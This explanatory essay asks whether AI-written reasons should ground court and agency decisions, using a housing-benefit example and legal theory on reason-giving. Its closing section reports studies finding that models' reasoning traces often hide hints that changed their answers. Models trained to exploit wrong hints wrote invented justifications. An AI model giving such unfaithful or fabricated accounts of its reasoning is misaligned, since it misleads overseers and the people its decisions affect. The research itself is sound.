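# Whether AI systems' apparent reasoning should be accepted as grounds for legal or institutional decisions

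## The question, and why official decisions carry reasons

Courts, benefit offices and arbitrators make decisions that bind people who disagree with them, and the law often requires them to explain those decisions in writing. Language models, AI systems trained on text to produce text in reply to a prompt, can now write such explanations too. Given the facts of a dispute and the relevant statute, a model will produce paragraphs that identify the issue, state the legal test, apply it to the evidence and reach a conclusion. This is *apparent reasoning*, meaning text that has the form of reasons leading to a conclusion, whatever produced the conclusion. Legislators, judges and scholars now have to settle whether a court or agency should accept apparent reasoning as the ground of a binding decision, and they disagree.

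Suppose a woman receives housing benefit as a single adult, and the agency stops the payments because it finds that she lives with a partner. Her letter gives three paragraphs of reasons, all written by an AI system. The first states that a man gives her address as his own, and the second that both their names are on an electricity bill. The third sets out the legal test, under which two people count as a couple if they share a household and live together as partners, and concludes that these two do. The letter is clear and states the test correctly, but a lodger would also share her address and might well have his name on the bill.

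### Finding material, drafting reasons and deciding

The value of the three paragraphs depends partly on what the AI system did before the letter went out. If an official had used it only to search the agency's records, then weighed the bill and written the letter herself, the system would have been finding material. Here it did more. The official may have concluded that the woman had a partner and asked the system to write up the reasons, in which case it drafted the letter. Or the system may have compared the records, reached the finding and produced the letter, which the official merely released. In that case the system made the decision, even though the letter has a person's name at the bottom. The claimant cannot tell which happened, because the letter would read the same.

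Judges have already used language models in their cases. Hendrickx (2024), in *The Judicial Duty to State Reasons in the Age of Automation?*, gathers examples, all involving OpenAI's ChatGPT. An Indian High Court judge asked it for a summary of case law to help justify refusing bail to a man accused of assault and murder. A US appeals judge asked it what "physically restrained" ordinarily means, because a robbery case depended on the phrase. A UK Court of Appeal judge had it write part of a judgment, and a Dutch court asked it factual questions to calculate damages. In 2023 a Colombian judge deciding whether the parents of an autistic child were entitled to healthcare benefits asked it legal questions about the cost and reimbursement of treatment. That comes fairly close to asking it for the decision. But even a summary of case law can partly decide a case if it omits the best precedent for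 one side.

Hendrickx distinguishes systems that support a judge from systems that decide alone, and in 2024 did not expect European courts to use the second kind in the foreseeable future. Agencies decide far more cases than courts do, and are probably under more pressure to automate.

### How a model produces an answer and a reasoning trace

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words. It computes a probability for every token that could come next, then software picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the process until the answer is complete. The probabilities depend on billions of numerical settings. Developers adjust these first by having the model predict the next token across an enormous body of text, and then by rewarding answers that people or automatic checks rate well. Many current models also write a *reasoning trace* (or chain of thought)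 before the answer, in which the model might list the facts, try out a reading of the statute and correct itself step by step. The trace is generated token by token, like the answer. Since each new token depends on the text so far, the trace can change the answer, and developers train models to write traces that end in correct answers more often. Users can often choose how much of this reasoning a model does. *Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?* (2026), a study of European Court of Human Rights cases, ran OpenAI's GPT-5.4 at "medium" reasoning effort. The paragraphs in the claimant's letter are part of the answer, not a trace, and a model will write similar paragraphs for a decision that an official has already made. Researchers dispute whether either kind of text accurately describes the factors that produced the result.

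### How far judges already use these tools

The best figures on judges' use of AI come from the United States. For *Artificial Intelligence in Federal Courts* (2026), Jaitley, Linna and colleagues surveyed a stratified random sample of 502 of the 1,738 federal bankruptcy, magistrate, district and appeals court judges, and 112 replied in December 2025. In Northwestern University's *Federal Judges Report Broad Adoption of AI Tools*, Linna describes the survey as the first that the team knows of to use a random sample of federal judges.

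More than 60% of those who replied had used at least one AI tool in their judicial work, but only 22.4% did so weekly or daily. Law360's *Majority Of Federal Judges Using AI For Work, Study Says* splits that figure into about 17% weekly and 5% daily. Another 38.4% had never used any of the tools on the list. The tasks lean heavily towards finding material:

| Use | Task | Share of judges |
|---|---|---|
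| Finding material | Legal research | 30.0% |
| Finding material | Reviewing documents | 15.5% |
| Drafting | Drafting documents filed in cases | 1.8% |
| Drafting | Editing documents filed in cases | 2.7% |
| Deciding | Informing decisions | 4.5% |
| Deciding | Making decisions | 1.8% |

Of the 110 judges who answered this question, two (1.8%) ticked the option "Make decisions". It gave no further detail, so they could have had quite different things in mind.

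These numbers are probably low. Fifteen judges ticked "I don't use AI in my work" a few questions after reporting that they used one of the listed tools, three of them weekly. Judges also had to report their clerks' use, and some wrote that they did not know what their clerks did. Jaitley and colleagues acknowledge that people who worry about how AI use looks may not have responded or may not have answered candidly. The answers are also a year old. By March 2026, federal judges were exploring AI for jury instructions, procedural histories and questions to ask at hearings, according to Bloomberg Law's *Courts Explore More AI Use as Lawyers Take the Lead, Judges Say* (2026).

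The judges' comments show why many hold back from using AI. One described a clerk who finished a legal memo and then, out of curiosity, had an AI tool write its own version. Ten of the eleven cases it cited were fake. Another judge had heard from a colleague about a transcript summary that included a witness who never testified. A reader could not detect either error from the prose alone.

### What reasons are for

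A court or agency under a *duty to give reasons* must state the grounds of its decision, though how much it must state varies. *Beyond Probabilistic Similarity* (2026), a paper on AI search tools for legal texts, points out that Brazil's constitution makes an unreasoned judicial decision void. In Europe, the duty is part of the right to a fair trial under Article 6 of the European Convention on Human Rights. The European Court of Human Rights expects national courts to answer the arguments that could decide a case, but not every argument.

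Much of the case for the duty to give reasons rests on its effect on the person who decides. Writing slows her down and shows her the gaps in her reasoning. Wasserman Rozen, Elkin-Koren and Gilad-Bachrach (2023), in *The Case Against Explainability*, describe a circular effect in which an official who knows she will have to defend a decision leans towards decisions she can defend. Katz and Zamir (2025), in *Law, Justice and Reason-Giving*, likewise treat more deliberate thinking and closer adherence to legal norms as the expected benefits of writing. The legal philosopher Frederick Schauer (2009), in *Thinking Like a Lawyer*, notes how often judges say that a judgment "will not write", meaning that they cannot defend the outcome in writing. He takes the phrase as a sign that a sense of the right outcome tends to come before the legal support for it. It is also a sign that judges can fail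 to find that support.

A language model makes that failure much rarer. If asked, it will write reasons to stop the woman's benefit, and usually reasons to continue it as well. An official who decides first and leaves the write-up to the system has lost a check on her own judgment, even if every sentence in the letter is accurate, because a good deal of the discipline used to come from drafting the reasons.

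Reasons also tell the person who lost why she lost, and let her appeal. The claimant learns that the agency relied on the address and the bill, so she knows to send a tenancy agreement and proof of rent. A tribunal can see which legal test the agency applied. For these purposes, whether the address and the bill were the actual grounds matters more than who wrote the text. If the agency acted on something else, such as a score from a fraud-detection program, she will rebut the wrong grounds in her appeal.

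Wasserman Rozen and colleagues are more critical. They identify four purposes of giving reasons: improving decisions, providing due process, respecting human agency and strengthening the decider's authority. They argue that explanations generated for the people an AI system affects serve only the last. On their account, giving reasons in law works by restraining human judgment, and a machine has no reputation to protect or colleagues to impress. They seem right that giving reasons doesn't restrain a machine in this way. But they go too far on due process, because a claimant who learns of the joint bill can contest it whether a person or a machine wrote the explanation. Their concern about authority still holds, because fluent reasons make people more willing to accept a decision and can do so even when the other purposes have not been met.

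Respect is harder to define. Kochan (2026), writing in the *Harvard Journal of Law & Public Policy*, traces it in American law to the Declaration of Independence, whose signers thought they owed the world a statement of their causes before they acted. On this view, the decider owes the person reasons even if they persuade nobody and no appeal is possible. If nobody at the agency has read the reasons it gives, it is hard to see how giving them shows respect.

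Some scholars doubt that giving reasons reliably secures these benefits. In *The Rule of Law as the Rule of Reasons*, Cohen (2009) questions whether a legal system must give public reasons to conform to the rule of law. In a separate article on judges, Cohen concludes that giving reasons can rarely guarantee any value fixed in advance, because much depends on how decision-makers understand the task. An official who treats giving reasons as a formality will get little discipline from it, with or without AI. A machine-drafted letter should therefore be compared with the letters agencies actually send, some of which consist of stock paragraphs.

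### Schauer on commitment

Reasons also guide later cases. Schauer observes that a reason is almost always broader than the decision it supports. Someone who carries an umbrella because rain is forecast implies that he will carry one whenever rain is forecast. Similarly, a court that gives a reason in effect announces a rule. In *Griswold v. Connecticut* (1965), the US Supreme Court struck down Connecticut's ban on contraceptives because such laws restrict privacy, and courts could then rely on privacy in cases that had nothing to do with contraception.

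Schauer argues that this generality commits a court to following its stated reason in later cases, at least presumptively, because other people rely on that reason much as they rely on a promise. A later court may depart from the reason if it finds a real difference between the cases, but a court that drops its reason as soon as it becomes inconvenient is open to the charge of being unprincipled. Schauer's example is *Shelley v. Kraemer* (1948), where the Supreme Court reasoned that private discrimination becomes the state's action when courts enforce it, and then declined to apply that reason to wills and to the law of trespass.

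This gives a practical test for the claimant's letter. If a shared address and a joint bill make two people a couple, the agency is committed to treating every pair of flatmates with a joint bill the same way. It would surely refuse to do that, so the stated reason is incomplete. Either the agency has some further ground or it has no adequate one.

Someone also has to be bound by the commitment, and only the agency can be. A language model is not answerable for later cases. Unless the agency supplies its earlier letters, each run starts from the prompt, and a claimant with identical facts might receive different grounds the following week. An agency that sends ten thousand machine-drafted letters commits itself to the reasons in all of them, though its staff may never have read them. Schauer notes that courts sometimes give narrow reasons, or none, because they cannot foresee the cases to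 which a broad reason would commit them. Someone has to exercise the same caution over the agency's letters, and a system that drafts them one at a time is badly placed to do so.

### Fuller on participation

In *The Forms and Limits of Adjudication*, the American legal theorist Lon Fuller (1978) defines adjudication by how the affected person takes part. An institution guarantees her the chance to present proofs and reasoned arguments. Impartiality alone does not make a decision adjudication. A judge at a livestock fair must be impartial, but nobody has a right to argue with him about the cattle. A judge in court must also listen to counsel's arguments, while voters are free to ignore the arguments they are offered.

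Adjudication requires a rational decision because a party can influence the outcome only through argument. If the decision makes no pretence of rationality, Fuller writes, the proceeding becomes "a farce". Steilen (2011), in *The Democratic Common Law*, finds the same requirement in modern common-law courts, which must engage the parties' arguments when they work out how the law applies. Bargains and elections do not carry this requirement. A farmer who trades potatoes for onions does not have to defend the trade on general grounds, and an election result stands because the majority wanted it.

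Fuller thought some disputes unsuitable for this treatment, such as how to divide a collection of paintings between two museums, because where each painting goes changes the value of all the others. The housing case is an ordinary dispute, in which the woman claims a right under a rule and evidence bears on whether she has it.

Suppose she had told the agency, before it decided, that the man was her lodger. The three paragraphs support the agency's conclusion but do not address her explanation. An official can easily fix the text by pasting her explanation into the prompt, and the system will add a sentence that deals with it. But Fuller's account also requires that her argument could have changed the outcome. If the official had already decided when the drafting began, her argument could change only the wording.

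### Decisions that stand without reasons

A defender of machine-drafted decisions can fairly reply that legal decisions are often made without stated reasons. Jurors give none, and courts typically forbid them to. In its 2006 term the US Supreme Court received 8,922 petitions, most of them requests to hear an appeal, and decided 73 cases with full opinions. It usually refuses a petition in a single line. Trial judges rule on objections with one word. *Within the Sound of Silence* uses the growing number of unexplained orders on courts' so-called shadow dockets to examine whether reasons are always desirable, given that they can conflict with other values in the legal process. Arbitrators often don't have to give reasons either. The US Supreme Court held in *United Steelworkers v. Enterprise Wheel & Car* (1960) that they have no obligation to the court to give reasons for an award, and England's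 Arbitration Act 1996 lets the parties agree to an award without reasons.

Each of these settings, however, has another feature that makes reasons less necessary. Jurors are citizens who must persuade one another after hearing evidence in open court under a judge's instructions, and Wasserman Rozen and colleagues point to that deliberation as the restraint that replaces written reasons. Schauer adds that twelve people may agree on a verdict without ever agreeing on why, and compares the jury's silence to the secret ballot. When the Supreme Court declines a case, the lower court's decision stands, and the refusal is not a ruling on who was right. A judge gives a one-word ruling on an objection moments after the lawyers have argued the point aloud, and a higher court can review it. The parties to an arbitration consented to it, chose the arbitrator, and could have asked for a reasoned award.

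The housing claimant has none of these. She did not agree to let the agency decide without explanation, no group of citizens deliberated over her case, and no earlier reasoned decision supports the letter. She and a tribunal have only the three paragraphs to go on. An agency that wanted to rely on an AI system without dependable reasons would have to offer some other support, most obviously a tested record of deciding such cases correctly. Juries have never had to produce such a record, but their authority does not come from their error rate.

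## Causes, motives and justifications as kinds of reason

If the housing claimant asks why her benefit stopped, she could get three answers that are all true and all different.

A *causal explanation* is an account of what made a decision come out as it did. Suppose the agency runs a fraud-detection program over its claims, and her claim scored high because she had changed her phone number twice in a year. The score sent her file to an official who would otherwise never have opened it. A *motivating reason* is the consideration on which a decision-maker acted. The official found a note in which a neighbour called the man her boyfriend, believed it and stopped the benefit. A *justifying reason* is a consideration of law or fact that supports a decision, whether or not anyone acted on it. The shared address and joint electricity bill support this decision a little. A mortgage application in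 which the pair described themselves as a couple would support it strongly, even if the official never read it.

The neighbour's note is also a cause, because without it the official would have closed the file. The phone numbers are only a cause, since nobody thought they showed that she had a partner. The letter mentions neither. Even if every sentence in it is accurate and the decision is right, the claimant may collect evidence about the bill and never learn of the neighbour's accusation.

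Philosophers often call justifying reasons "normative reasons". A person can have a motive without having a normative reason. *Machine Learning and the Re-Enchantment of the Administrative State* (Sarid and Ben-Zvi, 2023) gives the example of a lactose-intolerant woman who turns down cake because she wrongly believes that it contains milk. Her belief is her motivating reason, but she has no normative reason to refuse the cake, because it would not have harmed her. *Justifiability and AI* (Babic, Cohen and Savulescu, 2026) describes a man who donates blood to find out whether he has a blood-borne disease. His wish to know explains his donation but does not justify it, because he could have gone to his doctor without putting anyone at risk.

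These writers use the word "cause" differently. For Sarid and Ben-Zvi, a causal account of the woman's refusal would describe groups of neurons and contain no reasons, whereas Babic and colleagues treat a motivating reason as a kind of cause. They differ partly because causal explanations can be fine-grained or coarse. A fine-grained explanation describes neurons or a model's numerical settings, while a coarse one shows which facts made the difference, for instance whether the claimant would have kept her benefit if there had been no joint bill. Legal scholars who dismiss causal explanations usually have the fine-grained kind in mind, but the claimant would want the coarse kind.

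### The argument that justifying reasons are enough

Henrik Palmer Olsen and Jacob Livingston Slosser, legal scholars at the University of Copenhagen, have argued with several co-authors that the law needs only justifying reasons. In *Thoughts on the Black Box*, Slosser (2022) argues that when an agency explains a refusal, nobody asks how the caseworker's brain produced it, which of her thoughts mattered most or how she overcame her biases. The applicant is protected because she can challenge the decision and have someone test it against its legal basis, and for that she needs reasons that connect the facts to the rule. Even an accurate description of the caseworker's neurons or a model's settings would not supply those reasons. An agency that uses AI should therefore meet "the human standard of reason giving, no more, no less".

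Another advantage of keeping the existing standard, according to Slosser, is that the agency remains fully responsible for its decisions, however it reaches them, and people can question them in ordinary language. He acknowledges that the standard is not high. A typical refusal contains boilerplate about the rules, a vague statement that the applicant's information did not meet the criteria, and instructions for reapplying or appealing.

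The argument works well against a demand that agencies publish the inner mathematics of their models, which would help almost no claimant, but it is much weaker against a demand for the coarse kind of causal explanation. The law also often requires more than a ground that would support the decision. In Denmark, where Slosser and Olsen work, an agency's explanation must be truthful. EU law expects a statement of reasons to contain the considerations of fact and law that determined the decision, so a ground found afterwards does not meet this expectation.

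### The administrative Turing test

The Copenhagen group also proposed a way to check whether an AI system meets the human standard. They borrowed it from Alan Turing, who suggested in 1950 that a judge exchange typed messages with a person and a machine in separate rooms. If the judge could not tell which was which, the machine had passed. The version for agencies runs as follows:

1. The agency gives the same case to a human caseworker and to an AI system.
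2. Each produces a draft decision.
3. A senior civil servant receives both drafts without knowing where either came from.
4. She takes the one that decides the case more convincingly and explains it satisfactorily to the citizen, finalises it and signs it.
5. The agency adds the signed decision to the data from which the system learns.

The group would allow machine drafts only where a person cannot readily tell them from human ones. In a variant, the agency randomly assigns some cases to the system for drafting and the rest to caseworkers. Either way, people keep writing decisions from scratch. Otherwise the system would learn mostly from its own output or from an ageing data set, and would miss changes such as a new way of diagnosing an illness.

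Slosser thinks the test suits routine areas in which an agency decides many similar cases on paper, but he is less sure about hard cases. He also warns that applicants might accept a boilerplate explanation from a human but reject the same words from a machine, and that tying AI to the present standard could make it harder to get agencies to explain their decisions better.

A blind comparison is useful when the two drafts disagree. If one stops the claimant's benefit and the other continues it, the senior official has to work out which is right, and she can't simply defer to the machine because she doesn't know which draft it wrote. But if both drafts stop the benefit, she can't learn from the comparison whether the system relied on the address or on the phone numbers. Passing as human has also become much easier since Slosser was writing in April 2022, months before ChatGPT came out, and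 models can now do much more than produce fluent legal prose. And an agency that pays a caseworker to draft every case in parallel saves no labour, so in practice it would probably run the comparison on a sample.

The American law professor Eugene Volokh has proposed a similar test for courts, in which expert judges compare opinions written by AI with those written by people. Pasquale and Malgieri (2023) object in *Generative AI, Explainability, and Score-Based Natural Language Processing in Benefits Administration* that the work of courts changes, so nobody knows how long a pass would remain valid. The Copenhagen version largely avoids this problem because it runs continuously.

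### Do courts look for motives?

Sarid and Ben-Zvi think the argument from the unreadable brain fails to address what courts ask of agencies. They are discussing systems whose predictions nobody can independently check on receiving them, such as a score for the likelihood that a defendant will reoffend on bail, and not face recognition, where a person can compare the photographs. They accept that neurons are irrelevant, because facts about a brain cannot count in favour of a decision about bail, but they deny that this puts people and machines in the same position. A caseworker can usually say what she took into account, and others can believe her account and then dispute it as a justification, whereas an opaque score comes with no such account to dispute.

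Sarid and Ben-Zvi support this with case law. In *Flannery v Halifax Estate Agencies* (2000), the English Court of Appeal held that fairness entitles the parties, especially the loser, to know why they won or lost. In *Department of Commerce v. New York* (2019), the US Supreme Court reviewed the Commerce Secretary's decision to add a citizenship question to the 2020 census. He had said the answers would help enforce the Voting Rights Act. Chief Justice Roberts wrote that agencies must "offer genuine justifications for important decisions", and the Court sent the matter back because the stated reason appeared contrived. Sarid and Ben-Zvi stress that the Court examined the considerations that had convinced the Secretary, not whether a good reason for the question existed.

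The census case strongly supports the view that motives matter to the law, but it is unusual. American courts look beyond an agency's official record only on a strong showing of bad faith or improper behaviour. In most cases judges presume that the stated reasons are the real ones and never investigate, so claimants rarely get to test an agency's motives.

Agencies sometimes instead explain how they designed the system, what data they trained it on and how they guarded against bias. Sarid and Ben-Zvi compare this to an official who refuses a benefit and, when the applicant asks why, explains which laws she was appointed under and how careful she is to avoid prejudice. Her answer may be true and useful, but it isn't about the applicant. They conclude that relying on an opaque prediction always involves a moral loss, though they grant that it may well be justified in many cases because the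 predictions are so useful.

Their argument also fits a scoring program better than it fits a language model, because a scoring program produces only a number, while a language model will give an account of its answer when asked. Researchers can test whether that account is faithful, meaning that it identifies the factors that produced the answer and how they did so.

### Whose reasons count

Slosser and Olsen (2025) replied in *Why AI's lack of motivation doesn't preclude legal explainability*, published in *Internet Policy Review*. They agree that a legal explanation must justify the decision, but they see no link between justifying a decision and having been motivated by the justification. They write that a caseworker's motives are hidden in her head and may be completely arbitrary in relation to what supports the decision in law: "What matters is the quality of the justificatory reasons,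 and only that." They add that people tend to retrofit explanations to their own behaviour, and that this failing is a major reason why the law came to require decisions that others can review.

They also say that their critics focus on the official's motives when, if motives count at all, only the institution's do. The official acts for the institution, so when asked to elaborate on a decision, she has to reconstruct the institution's reasons and leave out her own.

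In their reply, Slosser and Olsen slightly overstate Sarid and Ben-Zvi's position, attributing to them the view that an AI system cannot produce justifying reasons because it has no motives. Sarid and Ben-Zvi actually complain that these systems do not reveal the reasons behind their predictions, which is a complaint about access to those reasons.

The point about institutions is partly correct, since an official's private dislike of a claimant is not the agency's ground for a decision. But Sarid and Ben-Zvi had already written about official reasons, and they take the census case to show that a body with many decision-makers can have motives. Institutions can also misstate their motives. Suppose managers had told staff to stop 500 benefits before the end of the quarter. The agency's motive would be to meet the target, but the letter would still cite the address and the bill. Referring to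 the agency instead of the official settles whose motive is relevant, but not whether the letter has to state it.

### A rationale written after the score

Pasquale and Malgieri worry about one way an agency could combine two AI systems. The first would score disability claims by comparing their wording with the wording of past claims. An applicant might need 100 points to qualify, and she would lose 50 if she could walk, or only 25 if she needed a walker and could manage no more than 300 feet. Those rules are easy to follow, but a machine-learning system would find exceptions, and exceptions to the exceptions, until nobody could put the result into words. The agency could then have a language model, trained further on past rulings, write an opinion that fits the score.

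They argue that such an opinion is a misleading construct, designed to suit an outcome produced by other means. A claimant could refute every paragraph of it without changing the score. They also object that language models merely predict the next word and do not understand the cases they write about. Better models might resolve that objection, but they would not fix the mismatch between the score and the opinion, because even a brilliant human lawyer who had never seen the scoring system would write an equally misleading opinion.

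Their remedy is to use the score to grant benefits but never to refuse them. They cite figures for 1,041,383 people who applied for US disability insurance in one year. The agency allowed 36% of the claims at first and 59% in the end, so more than 200,000 people waited for money they were due, some for years. The agency could use a score to pick out the clearest claims and pay many such people at once without written reasons, because someone who gets her benefit has nothing to contest. A person would decide any other plausible claim. This seems sensible for a benefit that everyone who qualifies receives. It would not work for a fixed supply of donor kidneys, where moving one patient up the list moves another down.

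Pasquale (2025) goes further in *Reason-Giving Without Reasoners*, arguing that decision-makers cannot delegate their duty to think about a case, except in simple, low-stakes matters such as fishing licences. He discusses Nevada, where the employment department planned to have a Google AI service read the transcripts and evidence from unemployment-benefit hearings and draft rulings, cutting the time for each from three hours to five minutes. A human referee would review and sign each draft, but Pasquale asks whether referees would do more than approve plausible text to keep up their productivity.

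Pasquale's main authority is *Tickner v Chapman*, an Australian case about a proposed bridge to Hindmarsh Island. A statute required a government minister to consider representations from the public, and he relied on a summary of them. Justice Burchett held that the minister had to apply his own mind to the issues. Staff could help him find out what the documents contained, but he could not simply adopt their view of what the documents were worth. The stated reasons must therefore be the real ones, and the decision-maker must also have reached them by weighing the claimant's arguments. Pasquale concedes that it may be very hard to establish afterwards whether a decision-maker did this.

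### Justifiability in place of explanation

Babic and colleagues distrust after-the-fact explanations as much as Pasquale does, but draw nearly the opposite conclusion. They examine tools such as LIME, which explains the output of opaque models. If a bank's model refuses Steve a loan, LIME builds a much simpler model that would also have refused him, and reports which factors mattered in the simpler model, such as his income or his debts. LIME builds a different simple model for another applicant, because a simple model can match the bank's model for cases close to Steve's but not for every applicant. Steve therefore receives a rationalisation instead of the motivating reason he wanted from the bank.

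They advise people to stop looking for motivating reasons in complex models and to ask whether people can justify the results. Doctors still don't fully understand how paracetamol works, but patients trust it because trials and regulators support its use. People would stop trusting even a perfectly transparent rule for allocating organs if they found that it gave lower priority to patients who drive red sports cars. Their test case is a waiting list of 100 patients on which 50 white patients in their fifties and in poor health all rank above 50 Black patients in their twenties and in good health. A patient in 57th place needs a moral argument for that ranking, which an account of the model's workings would not provide. The argument might appeal to the outcomes, the procedure or both.

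They find a precedent in the courts. When an appeal judge suspects that the trial judge, a former prosecutor, favours the police, she reviews whether the reasons in the trial judge's opinion are sound rather than investigating the suspected bias. In a footnote, they allow an "extreme" exception for a trial judge who took a bribe.

That exception weakens the argument more than they admit. A bribed judge can write a flawless opinion, and if only the quality of the reasons mattered, the bribe would be irrelevant. Similarly, an agency that stops a woman's benefit because of her foreign surname can be acting unlawfully even if it could have cited an electricity bill instead. The appeal judge's restraint seems to show that courts presume decent motives until somebody produces evidence to the contrary.

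Babic and colleagues also say that justifications generally should not be automated because, at least for now, people should decide what is right. So their paper supports relying on an opaque model whose results people can defend, but it does not support an agency that has a machine write the defence.

### Whether judges must believe what they write

Legal scholars had a version of this argument about human judges long before AI. The American legal realists, most active in the 1920s and 1930s, charged that judges reach a result on other grounds and then find law to rationalise it. Scott Altman's *Beyond Candor* (1990) recalls their complaint that judges did not understand their own decisions, and cites Jerome Frank's *Law and the Modern Mind* (1930). The realists considered this a fault and urged judges to recognise their motives and disclose them, so their charge does not defend machines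 that rationalise in the same way.

David Shapiro defended judicial candor in a well-known 1987 article, asking who would be "Grinch-like enough" to argue against it. Fallon (2017), in *A Theory of Judicial Candor*, replies that almost no one would, though perhaps more people than one might expect, and that defining candor is the harder problem. He separates minimal obligations of candor, which a judge is highly culpable for breaching, from ideals that even the best judges do not fully meet. Shapiro's own modest standard allows a majority to rest its decision on a narrower ground than some of its members would like, and a judge breaches it only by writing or supporting a statement he does not believe.

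Some scholars think that judges may need to hold back their real views to protect the court's standing, win compliance with an unpopular ruling or keep the judges united. Hageman, in *Judicial candor and extralegal reasoning*, discusses reports that Chief Justice Roberts voted to uphold the Affordable Care Act's insurance mandate out of concern for the Supreme Court's legacy and his own. He holds that a judge with such reasons owes the public a legal justification "and no more". Krotoszynski (2022) objects to judges who use makeweight reasons. He observes that politicians routinely say one thing and do another, but they have won elections, while a federal judge with life tenure never faces the voters. He cites the philosopher Ronald Dworkin, who tied the legitimacy of a constitutional court's judgments to the quality and sincerity of its reasons.

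In *Judicial Sincerity*, Schwartzman (2008) defines a speaker as sincere if she intends to say something and believes it. He then compares two principles. The principle of public legal justification holds that adjudication is legitimate only if the judge has a sufficient reason for the decision and makes it known. The principle of judicial sincerity requires that the judge *believe* the published reason to be sufficient. A judge can satisfy one without the other, by publishing a sufficient reason that she doesn't believe is sufficient or an insufficient one that she does. The final version of his sincerity principle also forbids a judge to add further reasons to an opinion if she doesn't think them sufficient.

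The philosopher Martin Golding argued that whether a decision is justifiable depends on how well the judge reasons, not on whether the judge is sincere. Schwartzman accepts the logic but gives two replies. First, judges can offer only what they take to be good reasons, and they are more likely to find good ones if they believe in them. Second, if judges publish reasons they don't believe, the public cannot criticize the actual grounds for the decision, so mistakes in those grounds go uncorrected.

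Sincerity in this sense does not require a judge to state the reason that motivated him. Schwartzman imagines a judge who thinks that either of two grounds would be enough but much prefers the first, which his colleagues reject. The judge bases the court's opinion on the second and never mentions the first. He is sincere because he believes what he wrote, although he left out the reason he found most compelling. If candor means disclosing everything relevant, he was not candid, but on Schwartzman's view he had no duty to be.

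By the same standard, an official can sign the housing letter sincerely if she checks the machine's draft against the file and concludes that the address and the bill are enough, even though she did not write it and a score brought the case to her desk. She cannot do so if she releases it unread, because nobody at the agency would then believe the justification it gives, even if it is a good one. An unread letter is probably closest to a statement that the speaker did not intend to make, which Schwartzman counts as neither sincere nor insincere, like a slip of the tongue.

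### What each side has to assume

Justifying reasons are enough only if a reviewer can assess them without knowing what led to the decision. That is most plausible when the law and the facts allow only one answer. If the mortgage application is in the file, it hardly matters what motivated the official, because any competent decision-maker would have stopped the benefit. But if the man may be a lodger, a language model can write a respectable letter defending either decision. Something other than the quality of the reasons then settled the outcome, and the claimant has an interest in knowing what it was.

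This side must therefore also assume that agencies can catch improper causes by other means. Comparing results across thousands of claims, much as Babic and colleagues do with their waiting list, might expose a system that disfavours foreign surnames, but it would not expose an error found only in one woman's file.

Those who want motivating reasons must assume both that officials generally know why they decide as they do and will say so, and that a decision made with AI has no motive that anyone can state. Sarid and Ben-Zvi openly rely on the first assumption, which psychological research gives some grounds to doubt. The second is plausible when the AI supplies only a risk score, but doubtful when an official has studied an AI's draft and adopted it because it convinced her, since its reasons are then among her own. If a model could accurately report which facts had made the difference,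 the claimant would have the coarse causal explanation she wanted, and would probably not care whether it counted as a motive.

Pasquale's later argument depends on the strongest premise, which is that the agency wrongs the claimant if no official thought about her case, even if the letter gives the true grounds and those grounds are good. On this view, the agency owes her a person's attention as well as a correct and honest answer.

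## Whether a model's written reasoning shows how it reached its answer

The housing claimant wants to know which facts led to the decision against her. If a language model made the decision, the places to look are the paragraphs it wrote for her letter and the reasoning trace that came before them. Researchers have tested whether such text accurately describes how a model reached its answer, mostly by changing something in the prompt and checking whether the explanation mentions the change. Explanations often leave it out, though how often varies a lot between models and tests.

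### Faithful, correct and plausible

A faithful explanation names the factors that produced the answer, but it can leave out most of the model's internal calculations. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) sets four requirements for a faithful explanation. Every stated step has to matter, so that replacing it with its opposite would change the answer. The conclusion has to depend only on the stated reasoning. The explanation has to include every critical cause. The reasoning also has to be sound by the standards of its field, such as logic or law.

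They first say soundness is not strictly required, because a model can reason badly, but then include it among four jointly necessary conditions. For legal purposes it is better to leave it out. Suppose the claimant's letter had said her benefit was stopped because she changed her phone number twice. If that was the real cause, the letter would be faithful, and she would probably win her appeal by citing it. The letter she received is plausible, because it reads well and gives the kind of reasons an official would give. The decision may also be correct, if the man really is her partner. But she still doesn't know whether the address and the bill led to the decision.

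Barez and colleagues describe how researchers traced the internal calculations of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku as it added 36 and 59. Part of the network retrieved a stored pattern for adding something near 36 to something near 60, while other parts calculated the sum. When the researchers asked the model how it got the answer, it described the method children learn at school, adding digit by digit and carrying the one. The sum was correct, and the explanation was plausible but omitted the stored pattern. Barez and colleagues think such mismatches are hard to avoid because a model runs many calculations in parallel, while a written explanation presents a single sequence of steps.

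People still rely on these explanations. Barez and colleagues used a language model to classify 1,000 papers about reasoning traces and estimated that 21.7% based a method or a safety argument on the assumption that the traces are faithful. In law and finance, three of thirteen papers did so, a sample too small to generalise from.

### The hint test

Tracing a model's internal calculations is slow and doesn't yet work well on the largest systems. Most researchers use a simpler method that goes back to *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023). Turpin and colleagues gave GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 multiple-choice questions preceded by worked examples in which the correct option always had the same letter. The models often chose that letter for the new question too. Barez and colleagues recount that accuracy fell by as much as 36% on a set of tasks, and that the explanations never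 mentioned the pattern. They gave reasons for whichever option the model had picked. Turpin and colleagues also found explanations that justified stereotyped answers without mentioning the stereotype, which is closer to the risk that a claimant with a foreign surname faces.

Later versions of the test plant a hint that points to a particular answer. The researcher asks each question twice, once without the hint and once with it, and keeps only the cases in which the model switched to the hinted answer. The score is then:

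faithfulness rate = switched cases in which the reasoning mentions the hint ÷ all switched cases

If a hint changes 200 answers and the reasoning mentions the hint in 50 of those cases, the rate is 25%. Cases where the hint had no effect don't count, because an explanation can properly leave out something that made no difference.

Anthropic published the best-known results in April 2025, from tests in which prompts included a hint at the answer. When Claude 3.7 Sonnet switched to the hinted answer, its reasoning trace mentioned the hint 25% of the time. The rate for R1, a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, was 39%. When the prompt included a statement that the model had gained unauthorised access to the answer, the rates were 41% for Claude and 19% for R1. Traces that omitted the hint were longer on average than traces that mentioned it, so brevity doesn't explain the omissions.

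Anthropic also trained models on questions where following a wrong hint earned a reward. The models learned to follow the hint more than 99% of the time, but in most test settings fewer than 2% of their reasoning traces mentioned it. Many traces instead contained an invented argument for the wrong answer.

A low score is more informative than a high one. Reasoning that omits a hint that changed the answer is incomplete, but reasoning that mentions the hint may still leave out other influences, and the rest of it may have had no effect on the answer. Some researchers think the test exaggerates the problem, because reasoning can omit the hint and still describe much of what the model did. That is a fair point about the reasoning as a whole, but it would not help a claimant whose benefit depended on the omitted part.

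### Tests on newer models

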